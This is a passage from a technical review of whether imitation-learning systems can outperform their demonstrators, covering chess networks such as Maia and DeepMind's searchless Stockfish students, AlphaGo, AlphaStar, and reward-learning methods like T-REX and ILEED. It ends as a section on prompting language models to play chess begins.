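The guesses show how well a model could do without combining facts. A model with standard training scores 14 percentage points above the better guess when the halves come from different sources, so it does combine some facts across sources. But it combines them much less reliably than facts from the same source, even though it recalls single facts almost perfectly.

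Abreu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect models to combine facts to some extent. A model that memorises two-hop answers has to store one entry for every training example, while one that looks up two single facts in turn needs only one entry per single fact, plus a fixed amount of storage for chaining the lookups. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should start to combine facts once the two-hop examples outnumber the single facts by more than that fixed amount.

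The experiment only partly supports this. There were 80,000 two-hop examples and about 54,500 single facts, so the condition holds unless the fixed overhead is large, yet accuracy reached only 34%. Accuracy also rose steadily as the number of examples grew, with no sudden switch from memorising facts to combining them. The supply of examples is limited too, because each source can contribute only two-hop facts within its own knowledge. In preliminary experiments, larger models did little better.

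With chain of thought, the model writes down the intermediate entity, here Galadron Abyss, before the answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection, since for each of the two steps there is a source that knows it. The 62% is therefore not evidence that the model combines facts internally. It also works out to about 79% accuracy per step, which is lower than one might expect from a model that recalls single facts almost perfectly. The question format can't fully explain the shortfall, because the model reached 92% in the same format when both facts came from one source.

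### An opening specialist and an endgame specialist

A counterpart in chess would be a model trained on the games of an opening specialist and an endgame specialist. If it learned its openings mainly from the first and its endgames mainly from the second, it could beat both through skill selection.

This is harder in games than in the simulation, because a chess player has to move in every position, while a source with a high α leaves out facts it is unlikely to know. The opening specialist therefore adds weak endgame moves to the archive. If a model reads the whole list of moves, as ChessFormer does, and opens like the opening specialist, it will tend to play the endgame like that specialist too. A model that sees only the current board has less information to identify the player, so it is more likely to mix the two players' moves.

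Skill generalization would require combining what different players know, not just switching between them. Suppose the opening specialist knows that a certain line leads to a particular rook endgame, and the endgame specialist knows that this endgame is a win. Neither has a reason to choose the line, but a model that combined the two facts would.

No published study appears to have tested either idea with human players chosen for complementary strengths. The closest in design is *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022), which placed three simple grid-world tasks in a row: unlocking a door, crossing a strip of lava through a gap and reaching a green square. The three demonstrators were programs, each skilled at one task and acting mostly at random in the other two.

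Their method, ILEED, uses labels that record which demonstrator supplied each action. It assumes that a demonstrator follows an ideal policy with some probability and otherwise acts at random. It learns the ideal policy while estimating that probability for each demonstrator in each situation. The table gives average rewards, out of a maximum of 1.

| Chance of acting well outside own speciality | Best demonstrator | Plain cloning | ILEED |
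|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

ILEED beat the best demonstrator when the demonstrators were narrow specialists, while plain cloning never did. At the 1% level, ILEED's score fell to 0.10 without the labels and to 0.19 when it was limited to one skill level per demonstrator across all situations. So combining specialists here depended on knowing who was good at what, which a plain clone has to infer from the data.

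Beliaev and colleagues also tried ILEED on king-and-pawn chess endgames from Lichess. They grouped the players by rating and estimated one skill level per group, so the experiment did not test specialists. Both methods played poorly: ILEED lost an average of 3.3 pawns' worth of evaluation per move, and plain cloning lost 4.0.

In *Checkmating One, by Using Many*, Helfenstein, Czech and colleagues (2024) trained separate chess networks for the opening, the middlegame and the endgame, and switched between them by a fixed rule during search. This gained about 122 Elo points over a single network. All three networks learned from the same archive of games between players rated 2200 or higher, so the gain comes from dividing the game into phases rather than from combining players with different strengths. Frisoni and colleagues did combine networks that learned from different grandmasters, but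 their comparison with pooled training doesn't show whether one player's endgames made up for another's weaknesses.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) found clearer evidence that choosing between specialists improves chess play. They trained a team of ten players based on AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, and rewarded most of them for playing differently from one another. The best player overall was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, but it was not the best in any single opening. Choosing a player for each opening, based on results in other games from that opening, increased the advantage over AlphaZero to about 50 points. But these players learned from self-play rather than human games, and the selection used their results, which behavioural cloning does not use. The chosen player also played the whole game, so the experiment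 did not combine one player's opening with another's endgame.

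## Chess networks that copy humans by rating, or copy an engine

ChessFormer's demonstrators included everyone below a cut-off, so they varied widely in strength. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used much narrower pools in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They trained nine chess networks, called Maia, each on games between players in a single 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. The average and best players in such a narrow band are nearly equal in strength, so a network that plays well above its band is stronger than both.

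### Predicting the moves of one rating band

Each Maia network learned from 12 million Lichess games, excluding those at the fastest time controls. It uses the architecture of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, but learned from human games instead of self-play. The network receives the current position and each player's last six moves, and assigns a probability to every possible next move.

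Maia always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. It does no search, so it never examines the positions that might follow its move. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search, Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The Maia networks were tested on 10,000 games per rating band, excluding each player's first five moves and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. Each network best predicted the moves of players in or near its own band. At their best, the 1100 network predicted 50.8% of moves and the 1900 network 52.9%. Stockfish, limited to various search depths, matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and the best version of Leela matched 46%. The Maia networks also play much like each other. Even the 1100 and 1900 networks choose the same move 65% of the time.

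### The Maia bots' ratings on Lichess

Three of the networks play on Lichess as the bots maia1, maia5 and maia9. The table gives the ratings on their Lichess pages in late May and early June 2024, except for maia9's blitz rating, which comes from Lichess a few days later.

| Bot | Training band | Rapid rating | Compared with the middle of the band | Another rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1513 | about 360 above | 1432 (blitz) |
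| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1662 | about 110 above | 1657 (bullet) |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1782 | about 170 below | 1644 (blitz) |

The 800 points between the lowest and highest bands shrink to about 270 in rapid games and 210 in blitz.

In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues expected every Maia to play above its rating band. They compare each network to a committee of players whose individual mistakes average out. The notes to CSSLab's *maia-chess*, the project's code repository, also attribute the extra strength to playing the band's "average move", though it is actually the most common move. This is the same denoising that strengthened ChessFormer 1000. It explains why maia1 and maia5 play above their bands, and why the gain is larger at the lower level, where more of the errors probably differ from player to player. Choosing the most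 common move doesn't remove mistakes that many players share. Anderson and colleagues report that when a human makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be taken, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Because Maia plays the move it predicts, it would make those blunders too.

The most likely reason maia9 falls below its band is that it doesn't search. Denoising can't explain the shortfall. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced a human-like chess model called Allie and tested it in games against people of many strengths. All the systems without search, including one that switched between the Maia networks according to rating, did progressively worse against stronger opponents. A strong player's move often depends on calculating several moves ahead. A network without search has to estimate the result of that calculation from the position,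 and one missed tactic can lose the game even if most of its estimates are right.

The individual ratings are rough. On Lichess, maia1's rapid rating was 1642 on 10 June, 129 points higher than twelve days earlier. Drift of this size also adds to the uncertainty in ChessFormer's ratings, which depend on the Maia bots. But the pattern holds despite the drift. The higher figure for maia1 makes the range of the three bots' ratings even narrower, and maia9's blitz rating on Lichess was still only 1686 in April 2026.

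The bots are also predictable. A network plays the same move whenever a position recurs. CSSLab gives the bots opening books for variety, but an opponent who finds a win after the book's moves end can repeat it. This probably lowers all three bots' ratings somewhat, but it doesn't explain why one is far above its band and another below.

### Maia's successors

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that covers all skill levels. Allie reads a game as a list of moves, much as a language model reads text, and can search longer in positions where it predicts a human would think longer. With this search, its strength differed from its human opponents' by an average of 49 Elo points, and by no more than 95 in any 200-point rating group. An ordinary search using the same amount of computation matched opponents' strength less closely and did worse against players rated around 2500.

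In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained the newest version, Maia-3, on Lichess blitz games. Their architecture shares only its name with the ChessFormer models of Zhang and colleagues. On a common test set, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.7% for Allie without search, 55.9% for Allie with search, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia.

These figures are weak evidence of playing strength, because a model that gets better at predicting human moves also gets better at predicting human blunders. Monroe and colleagues judge Maia-3 by its predictions and measure strength on separate networks trained to copy an engine. Maia Chess, the project's website, describes an engine that can target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600, but the target only sets what kind of player the network predicts. *Matilda* (2026) describes a system that plays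 at more than 2500 Elo by adding search to Maia-3's predictions. Like Allie with search turned on, Matilda goes beyond plain imitation, because search chooses moves partly by what might follow them.

### Stockfish as the demonstrator

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind also trained a network that plays without search, but they used an engine's evaluations instead of human players' moves. Their dataset, ChessBench, contains about 530 million different positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion evaluations. This would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

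Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted each score into an estimated chance of winning with the formula

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

On a scale from 0% to 100%, an advantage of one pawn counts as 59%. The networks were trained to predict which of 128 equal intervals on this scale a value falls in, so they could learn values with the same kind of loss they would use to learn moves.

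They compared three training targets:

- **Chosen move.** The network predicts Stockfish's top move and plays the move it considers most likely. This is behavioural cloning with an engine as the demonstrator.
- **Position value.** The network predicts the chance of winning from a position. To play, it evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
- **Move value.** The network receives a position together with a move and predicts the chance of winning after that move. To play, it evaluates every legal move and picks the best.

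For this comparison, Ruoss and colleagues had three small networks of about 9 million parameters play each other. They first trained all three on positions from the same million games. The move-value network got about 1.6 billion examples and the others about 55 million each, because it had one example for each legal move and a typical position has around 30. They then repeated the test with 40 million examples for each network. The Elo figures are relative to the clone.

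| Training target | Elo, same games | Puzzles solved, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen move | 0 | 65.7% | 0 |
| Position value | +257 | 77.5% | +264 |
| Move value | +492 | 83.3% | +252 |

With equal numbers of training examples, networks trained on either kind of value play about equally well, and both are roughly 250 Elo points stronger than the clone, which is trained on the chosen move. The clone should score about 19% against either. The move-value network pulls further ahead when it gets about 30 examples from each position instead of one.

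Ruoss and colleagues think the clone does worse because its data contains less information. If Stockfish gives three moves winning chances of 62%, 61% and 5%, the clone learns only that the first is best, and its loss treats the other two as equally wrong.

This matters most when the network is unsure. Suppose it can't distinguish two similar kinds of position. In 55% of these positions, a sacrifice is the best move and gives a 90% chance of winning, but in the other 45% it gives only 10%. A quiet move gives 60% in both. A clone learns that Stockfish sacrifices 55% of the time, so it always sacrifices and wins 54% of its games. A network trained on values predicts 54% for the sacrifice and 60% for the quiet move, so it plays the quiet move.

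Ruoss and colleagues suspect that most of the gap would close if the clone learned Stockfish's full distribution over moves instead of only its first choice. Networks like AlphaZero's allow a partial check, because they learn both how often a search chose each move and how to predict the result. In the same paper's tournament, playing by value instead of by the likeliest move raised the rating of AlphaZero's network from 1777 to 1992 and that of a Leela network from 2292 to 2418. So learning more than the teacher's first choice doesn't seem to remove the whole advantage of playing by value. Part of that advantage may come from looking one move ahead, since a network playing by value evaluates the position after every legal move.

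### How close the student comes to its teacher

The largest model, with 270 million parameters, learned move values from all 10 million games. In 174 blitz games against humans on Lichess, it earned a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. In those games, when all of the model's top five moves appeared to win with more than 99% certainty, Stockfish checked them and chose among them, because the model sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. The rating covers only blitz on one website, and no rating here comes from slow games against grandmasters.

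Against other bots on Lichess, the same model was rated 2299, while its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, was rated 2713. The model's rating of 2895 comes from a different pool of opponents, so it does not mean that the model overtook its teacher. In a direct tournament, the teacher finished 412 Elo points ahead. With that gap, the model should score about 9 points in 100 games against the teacher.

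Stockfish can also play better than it did as the teacher. Evaluating each move separately wastes time on bad moves, and Stockfish's tournament rating rose from 2711 to 2935 when it could divide about the same total time freely among moves.

Ruoss and colleagues give several possible reasons why the model's Lichess rating is nearly 600 points lower against bots than against humans. The two pools of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. Humans often resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the model more chances to make a mistake. Bots may also punish its tactical mistakes more reliably. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that the model usually lost to bots because of a single tactical blunder.

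A network trained on Stockfish's 50-millisecond evaluations could in theory outplay Stockfish at that time limit. The evaluations contain errors, and a network that learns from many similar positions might average some of them out, much as ChessFormer did with human errors. In practice, the network's own errors are much larger, and they grow in unfamiliar positions. The 9-million-parameter version was rated 2054 against bots in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

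### How much a stronger teacher helps

The largest model is rated 2299 against bots, about 500 points above maia9, even though the positions it learned from came from ordinary Lichess players. The gap can't all be attributed to its teacher's strength, because the model is also much larger than Maia and learned values instead of moves.

The small clone of Stockfish is a closer match for Maia in size, with about as many parameters as one of the nine Maia networks, which have 92 million in total. Its rating can be estimated only roughly. Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter move-value model was rated 2025 in their main tournament. Their comparison of targets used a version of that model trained on a tenth as many games, and the clone finished 492 points behind it. That puts the clone somewhere around 1500 or below, no higher than the Maia bots. This estimate may be too low, because GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct,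 an OpenAI language model, solved a similar share of puzzles and was rated 1755 against bots. Maia also had twelve times as many games to learn from as the clone. Still, copying the moves of a far stronger player evidently doesn't guarantee strong play.

Strengthening Stockfish did little for a small network trained to copy it. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish up to ten times as long per move, the network's puzzle score stayed between 83% and 85%. Enlarging the network helped more, raising its tournament rating from 2025 with 9 million parameters to 2259 with 136 million, though doubling the size again added only 40 points. A small network apparently can't learn everything Stockfish already provides, so the network's capacity matters more than Stockfish's strength.

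### Searchless networks in 2026

Newer results suggest that this limit depends heavily on the network's design. Monroe and colleagues trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela had played against itself with search. In a tournament that fixed the DeepMind model's rating at 2299, their network reached 2466 when it chose moves by value and 2374 when it played its most likely move. The second method is also a form of cloning, but it copies a search's full distribution over moves. It beats the DeepMind model, a larger network that learned 15 billion move values, with less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. Part of this advantage comes from the design, which represents each square of the board separately and learns how squares relate to one another.

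Badanin combined the results of 64,746 games between chess models, including engines with search, into a single strength estimate for each. Matilda, which searches, came first at 2674. DeepMind's searchless models came second and third, at 2431 for the 136-million-parameter version and 2418 for the larger one. That difference is well within the margin of error, so doubling the size appears not to have made the model stronger. Badanin warns that the margins of error are too narrow, because one number per player cannot capture cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

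Search still makes a strong network much stronger. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the Leela network had a rating of 2418 without search and 2858 with it. Monroe and colleagues' network helped Leela, which used it with search, beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout tournament.

Search can also raise the level of the teacher during training. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes QUEEN, a language model trained on the results of search in seven successive rounds. Its rating on a Lichess-based scale rose from 1782 to 2697, with one dip. Each rating is based on only 32 games, so the individual steps are uncertain, but the total gain of 915 points is far larger than the noise. While a student of Stockfish learns from a fixed set of answers, repeated training of this kind, like AlphaZero's, uses search to produce better play than the network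 can alone, then trains the network on that play in the next round.

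## Adding a training signal to human records: AlphaGo, AlphaStar and ranked Atari play

Before AlphaZero, DeepMind built AlphaGo, a Go program that began with human games and then added self-play and search. DeepMind rated many combinations of these parts, so we can estimate how much of AlphaGo's strength came from imitation.

### AlphaGo's human-trained network

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, took 160,000 games from KGS, an online Go server. The players held ranks of 6 to 9 dan, the top of the server's scale. From the resulting 29.4 million positions, a 13-layer network learned to predict the human's next move, which is plain behavioural cloning. It predicted 57.0% of moves in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. (Its input included one piece of calculation, the outcome of "ladders",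 which are long forced chases. With only the board and recent moves, accuracy was 55.7%.)

Small differences in accuracy at predicting human moves had a large effect on play. The network that AlphaGo used in matches had an accuracy of 55.4%. When the networks played without search, a smaller one with 54.6% accuracy won 36% of games against it, and a larger one with 55.9% won 67%. These win rates imply a gap of about 220 Elo points between the smaller and larger networks, whose accuracy differed by 1.3 percentage points.

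Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo's variants against other Go programs on a scale tied to European champion Fan Hui's rating of 2908.

| Player | Elo | Highest KGS rank |
|---|---|---|
| Pachi, a program with search | 1298 | 2 dan |
| Human-trained network alone | 1517 | – |
| Crazy Stone, a program with search | 1929 | 6 dan |
| Human-trained networks with search | 2416 | – |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2890 | – |
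| AlphaGo on many machines | 3140 | – |

One dan rank on KGS corresponds to about 230 points, so the network alone is about one rank above Pachi and nearly two below Crazy Stone, or 3 to 4 dan. Its weakest demonstrators were 6 dan, so it fell short of the pool average and probably of every player it had learned from. The estimate is rough, because the programs may have earned their ranks with other versions or hardware. But it matches the pattern in chess, where maia9 learned from stronger players than the other two Maia bots did and was the only one of the three to fall below its band.

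### What self-play and search added

Silver and colleagues next made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, they adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a lead of about 300 points. These results put its Elo rating at roughly 1,600 to 1,750, still below 6 dan.

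Some of that improvement may be denoising. In these tests the copy sampled its moves from its probabilities, and training on wins concentrates probability on the moves that were already most likely. If the original also sampled its moves, the copy may have led partly because it sampled fewer bad ones. A match against the original at low temperature would have shown how much of the lead came from this.

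Self-play contributed more by providing training data for a second network, the value network, which predicts who will win from a given position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on the human games, but it memorised their results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so 29 million positions supplied only 160,000 independent outcomes. That was too few to train the value network well, although the games contained plenty of moves to imitate. They then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game, and the error became 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data.

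AlphaGo's search uses the human-trained network to propose moves. It evaluates the resulting positions with the value network and with rollouts, in which a fast, crude move predictor plays the game to its end. This predictor also learned from human games, and it correctly predicts only 24.2% of human moves. But the rules of Go determine who wins each rollout, so the search receives information that the move records don't contain.

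This explains the 2416 rating in the table. That version had no value network, so both of its networks only imitated humans, but search made it about 900 points stronger than the human-trained network alone. It was about two ranks above Crazy Stone and within the range of its demonstrators. The value network, trained on self-play games, added another 474 points. About two-thirds of AlphaGo's gain over the human-trained network therefore came from search and a third from self-play.

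These shares depend on the order in which one adds the parts, and they understate what imitation contributed. When Silver and colleagues replaced the human-trained network with a much simpler move predictor but kept the value network and rollouts, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2890 to 2077. The human-trained network was also better at suggesting moves for the search than its self-play copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one.

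The version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines beat Fan Hui 5–0 in their formal match, though he won two of their five faster, informal games. Extending the rating scale by 230 points per rank puts a 9-dan player at about 2,620, well below AlphaGo. It is less certain that AlphaGo also surpassed its best demonstrator, because KGS has no rank above 9 dan and a few of the players may have been much stronger than that.

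### Why the better predictor of human moves lost

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It began with random play and learned from its own searches, as AlphaZero later did. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on the KGS games.

The human-trained network predicted about 60% of human moves, more than either the 2016 network or the self-taught AlphaGo Zero. But in games where both used search, AlphaGo Zero overtook the human-trained player within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

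In the 2016 result, networks that predicted human moves better also played better. They all copied the same players and played worse than them, so a network that matched more human moves was mostly making fewer mistakes. A self-taught network can differ from humans because its move is better, so it can match fewer human moves and still be the stronger player.

Suppose 60% of strong amateurs defend a corner in some position, which gives them a 50% chance of winning, and 40% invade, which gives them 55%. A network that always defends matches more of the human moves than one that always invades, but it wins less often. Sampling at low temperature doesn't help a network trained to imitate these players, because it favors the most common move, which is the weaker one. Self-play can correct this preference because it trains the network on game results, and invading wins more often.

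Human games still gave the clone a better start, since AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules. But AlphaGo Zero's eventual advantage didn't depend entirely on looking ahead during play. After a longer run of 40 days with a larger network, its network had a rating of 3055 without search, compared with 1517 for the 2016 network trained on human games. The later network was much larger and had a better design, so not all of the difference comes from self-play. Still, the result shows that a network can play Go at a professional level without search if it learns from a strong enough source.

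### AlphaStar: imitation in a game too large to explore

In StarCraft II, players build bases and armies in real time and see only part of the map. An agent acting at random would almost never find a working strategy, so Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) relied heavily on human games in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained their agent, AlphaStar, on 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500 (the top 22%), then on games won by players rated above 6,200.

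DeepMind rated AlphaStar in games against humans before any reinforcement learning. StarCraft II has three playable races, and DeepMind trained a separate agent for each.

| Race | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

The imitation-only agents had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players, but everyone in their training data was above 78%. If the data represented that group evenly, only about a quarter of the demonstrators (6 of the 22 percentage points) were weaker than the agents, so the agents were probably below the pool average. They were also about 2,500 points below the players whose wins they trained on last. They exceeded the minimum rating for their training data but reached none of the three ceilings.

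Reinforcement learning added about 2,350 rating points on average to AlphaStar's agents and placed them above 99.8% of ranked players. The agents trained against a league of opponents, some of which specialised in exploiting their weaknesses. The final Terran and Zerg agents were far above the average of the demonstrator pool, but they were still rated below every player in the second set of human games, and therefore below the best demonstrator.

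Imitation continued to shape the agents after this stage. Vinyals and colleagues penalised them for moving too far from the imitation-only policy and rewarded them for following openings from human games, much as some other programs keep their search close to human play. The agents learned which strategies were worth practising from human records and how to play them well from the results of their own games.

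### Learning a reward from ranked games

AlphaGo and AlphaStar both had a reliable training signal to add to human records, because their games have a winner. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) studied what a learner can do without the game's own score. Their method, T-REX, needs only demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

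T-REX trains a network to assign a reward to each moment of play, so that clips from better games receive higher totals. If clips A and B have total rewards R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that B comes from the better game is

P(B better than A) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_A − R_B))

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with clips in place of players. Training raises the probability of the rankings that people supplied. A reinforcement learner then plays the game to maximise the learned reward.

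Suppose three games of Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, end with 10, 20 and 30 bricks broken, and are ranked in that order from worst to best. A reward of one point per brick fits this ranking and keeps rising past 30. An agent that optimises this reward can break 200 bricks, even though no demonstration shows how. A model trained only to imitate the three games would not be trained to favour the third.

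Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games with 12 ranked demonstrations each, and hid the on-screen score from the learner. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the games. It averaged 221 points in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 747 in Seaquest, where the best scored 600. But in Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. Many different reward functions can fit the same ranking of 12 demonstrations, and optimising some of them leads to useless play.

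Brown and colleagues used reinforcement learners stopped early in training as the demonstrators, rather than people. This left a lot of room for improvement, because the same kind of learner could play far better with more training. T-REX's gain over the best demonstrator is still real, since it was trained without the score.

A follow-up method, D-REX, needs no human rankings. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2020) train a clone and then make it play with increasing amounts of random noise. They assume that more noise means worse play, so they rank the games from most to least noisy and learn a reward from that ranking, as in T-REX. The ranking can be wrong if the clone has a harmful habit that noise interrupts, because the noisier games may then be the better ones.

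### Estimating who plays well

ILEED, the method that Beliaev and colleagues used to combine specialists, adds less information than T-REX. It uses only the labels showing who made each move, and gets no reward, ranking or practice at the game. For a position with n possible moves, its model of demonstrator i is

π_i(move) = ρ_i × π*(move) + (1 − ρ_i) / n

where π* is the ideal policy and ρ_i is the demonstrator's skill, between 0 and 1. If there are ten moves and the ideal policy always plays one of them, a player with a skill of 0.9 finds it 91% of the time and a player with a skill of 0.3 finds it 37% of the time.

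During training, ILEED gives higher skill estimates to players whose moves often match the policy it is learning, and then gives their moves more weight. In the king-and-pawn chess endgames, Beliaev and colleagues did not give ILEED the players' ratings. Its skill estimates still ranked the five rating groups correctly, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest.

Random moves in these endgames lost an average of 12.30 pawns each, compared with 3.27 for ILEED and 4.00 for plain cloning. Forced checkmates dominate these averages because Beliaev and colleagues scored each one as a loss of 100 pawns. By their rough estimate, ILEED allows a forced mate on about 3% of moves, the clone on 4% and a random player on 12%. They give no figure for the human players, so the result shows that ILEED improved on cloning, but not whether it reached any of the three ceilings.

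The formula also suggests that ILEED should help most when data is scarce and a few bad demonstrators can distort the result. If every departure from the ideal policy is random, averaging over the players doesn't change which move is most common. In an example from Beliaev and colleagues, one player chooses the best of three moves 80% of the time and another chooses it 40% of the time. ILEED recovers the 80%, while a plain clone learns 60%. But both rank the same move first, so they would play identically near temperature 0. With unlimited data, then, ILEED offers little beyond what a low temperature already provides.

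A robotics experiment fits this account. Six people of varying skill guided a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Across seven selections of their demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, while the strongest cloning method averaged 61.6%. But when the two methods learned from all the demonstrations, both succeeded 78.0% of the time.

The formula also cannot account for a mistake that most players share. If most of them take a poisoned pawn, random error cannot explain so many identical choices, so ILEED tends to treat the capture as part of the ideal policy. T-REX could in principle learn that the capture is bad if games with it consistently rank lower.

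### Beyond-expert claims from 2025

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest margins over a demonstrator. For each of six Atari games, their method, ILDE, received a tenth of the demonstrator's play up to the first lost life. The demonstrator was again a reinforcement learner rather than a person. ILDE beat it in all six games and averaged 5.33 times its score.

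ILDE plays the games itself and maximises the sum of three rewards. The first is higher when its play is hard to tell apart from the demonstration. The second, a curiosity reward, is higher when a model trained to predict the next screen in the demonstration fails to predict correctly. The third is higher for situations unlike those the agent has recently visited. ILDE does not receive the game's score during training.

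Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when they remove parts of this sum.

| Rewards used | Average score relative to demonstrator | Games won against demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Imitation and exploration | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Curiosity and exploration | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| All three | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Most of the improvement comes from curiosity, which rewards the agent for departing from the demonstration. Without the imitation reward, the agent still scores 4.71 times as much as the demonstrator. In BeamRider, one of the six games, the average score is 11,453 with or without the imitation reward. The reward does seem to matter in StarGunner, where the average rises from 16,526 to 25,361, above the demonstrator's 22,495. But this is weak evidence, because the standard deviation across ten runs is larger than either of the agent's averages.

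The overall average also depends heavily on Qbert, where ILDE scores 11 times as much as the demonstrator. Without that game, the average falls to about 4.1 times. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE benefits from games in which seeking novelty happens to earn points. An Atari player who survives longer and clears more levels sees new screens, so rewarding novelty indirectly rewards a higher score. In chess, an agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar positions could reach many of them and still lose.

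*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) introduces DIIQN, a method in which an agent learns from both the game's own reward and recordings of a demonstrator. The recordings show the sequence of game states but not the demonstrator's actions, so the agent infers each action by finding a similar change of state in its own play. It then weighs the demonstrator's choice against its own, and relies less on the demonstrator as it learns to expect higher rewards from its own actions.

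In four of five simplified Atari games, DIIQN scored 24% to 130% more than DQN, a standard reinforcement learner, after the same amount of training. In a separate comparison on three games, DIIQN beat its demonstrators, while three methods that imitate without using the game's reward did not.

Much of this result follows from the set-up. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis used DQN agents as demonstrators and deliberately stopped their training below the level that DQN eventually reaches. Ordinary reinforcement learning could therefore surpass them without demonstrations, given enough time. The recordings mainly sped up learning. In Freeway, the fifth game, DQN learned quickly by itself and the recordings made little difference.

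ChessFormer 1000 outplayed its demonstrators without a reward or any other correcting signal, because low temperature removed their scattered errors. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis therefore overstate their case when they argue that imitation without such a signal has "no mechanism to improve beyond the expert's limitations". Their claim does hold for mistakes that most demonstrators share, and a reward helps most with those.

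### Whether these methods still count as imitation

The methods differ in what they need besides the demonstrations.

| Method | Plays the game while learning | Uses the game's reward | Uses a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX | Yes | No | Yes |
| D-REX | Yes | No | Yes, made by adding noise |
| ILEED | No | No | No, but needs to know who made each move |
| ILDE | Yes | No | No |
| DIIQN | Yes | Yes | No |

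Of these methods, only ILEED imitates in the sense of the averaging argument. It learns what good play is solely from the moves the demonstrators chose, so it can still learn the mistakes they share. T-REX and D-REX imitate in a looser sense. They take their goal from the demonstrations but find their moves through practice, so they can go beyond the support limit and play moves that no demonstrator would.

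ILDE and DIIQN are better described as reinforcement learning with help from demonstrations. ILDE keeps most of its advantage without the reward for imitating, and DIIQN can learn from the game's reward even if its demonstrators are poor. The same description fits the final version of AlphaStar. AlphaGo is a mixed case, because the version rated 2416 used only networks that imitated humans and got its extra strength from search during play.

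Results from these systems therefore can't show whether a plain clone can beat its demonstrators. ILEED comes closest to a fair test, but it has beaten the best demonstrator only in simple grid worlds where the demonstrators were programs designed to make random errors.

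## Telling a language model to play like a grandmaster

Some general-purpose language models can play chess because their training text includes records of games. Without retraining such a model, users can try to get stronger play from it by changing the prompt, the text that the model receives. Naming two grandmasters as the players in the prompt is a form of conditioning. If the model has learned to imitate both grandmasters and weaker players, this prompt should raise its play above the average level of the players it learned from, and at best to the grandmasters' level.

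A "grandmaster" prompt can also improve play by restoring the format in which the model learned the games, or by getting the model to reason in words before it chooses a move. An improvement therefore doesn't show by itself that the model switched to imitating better players.

### A text predictor that plays chess

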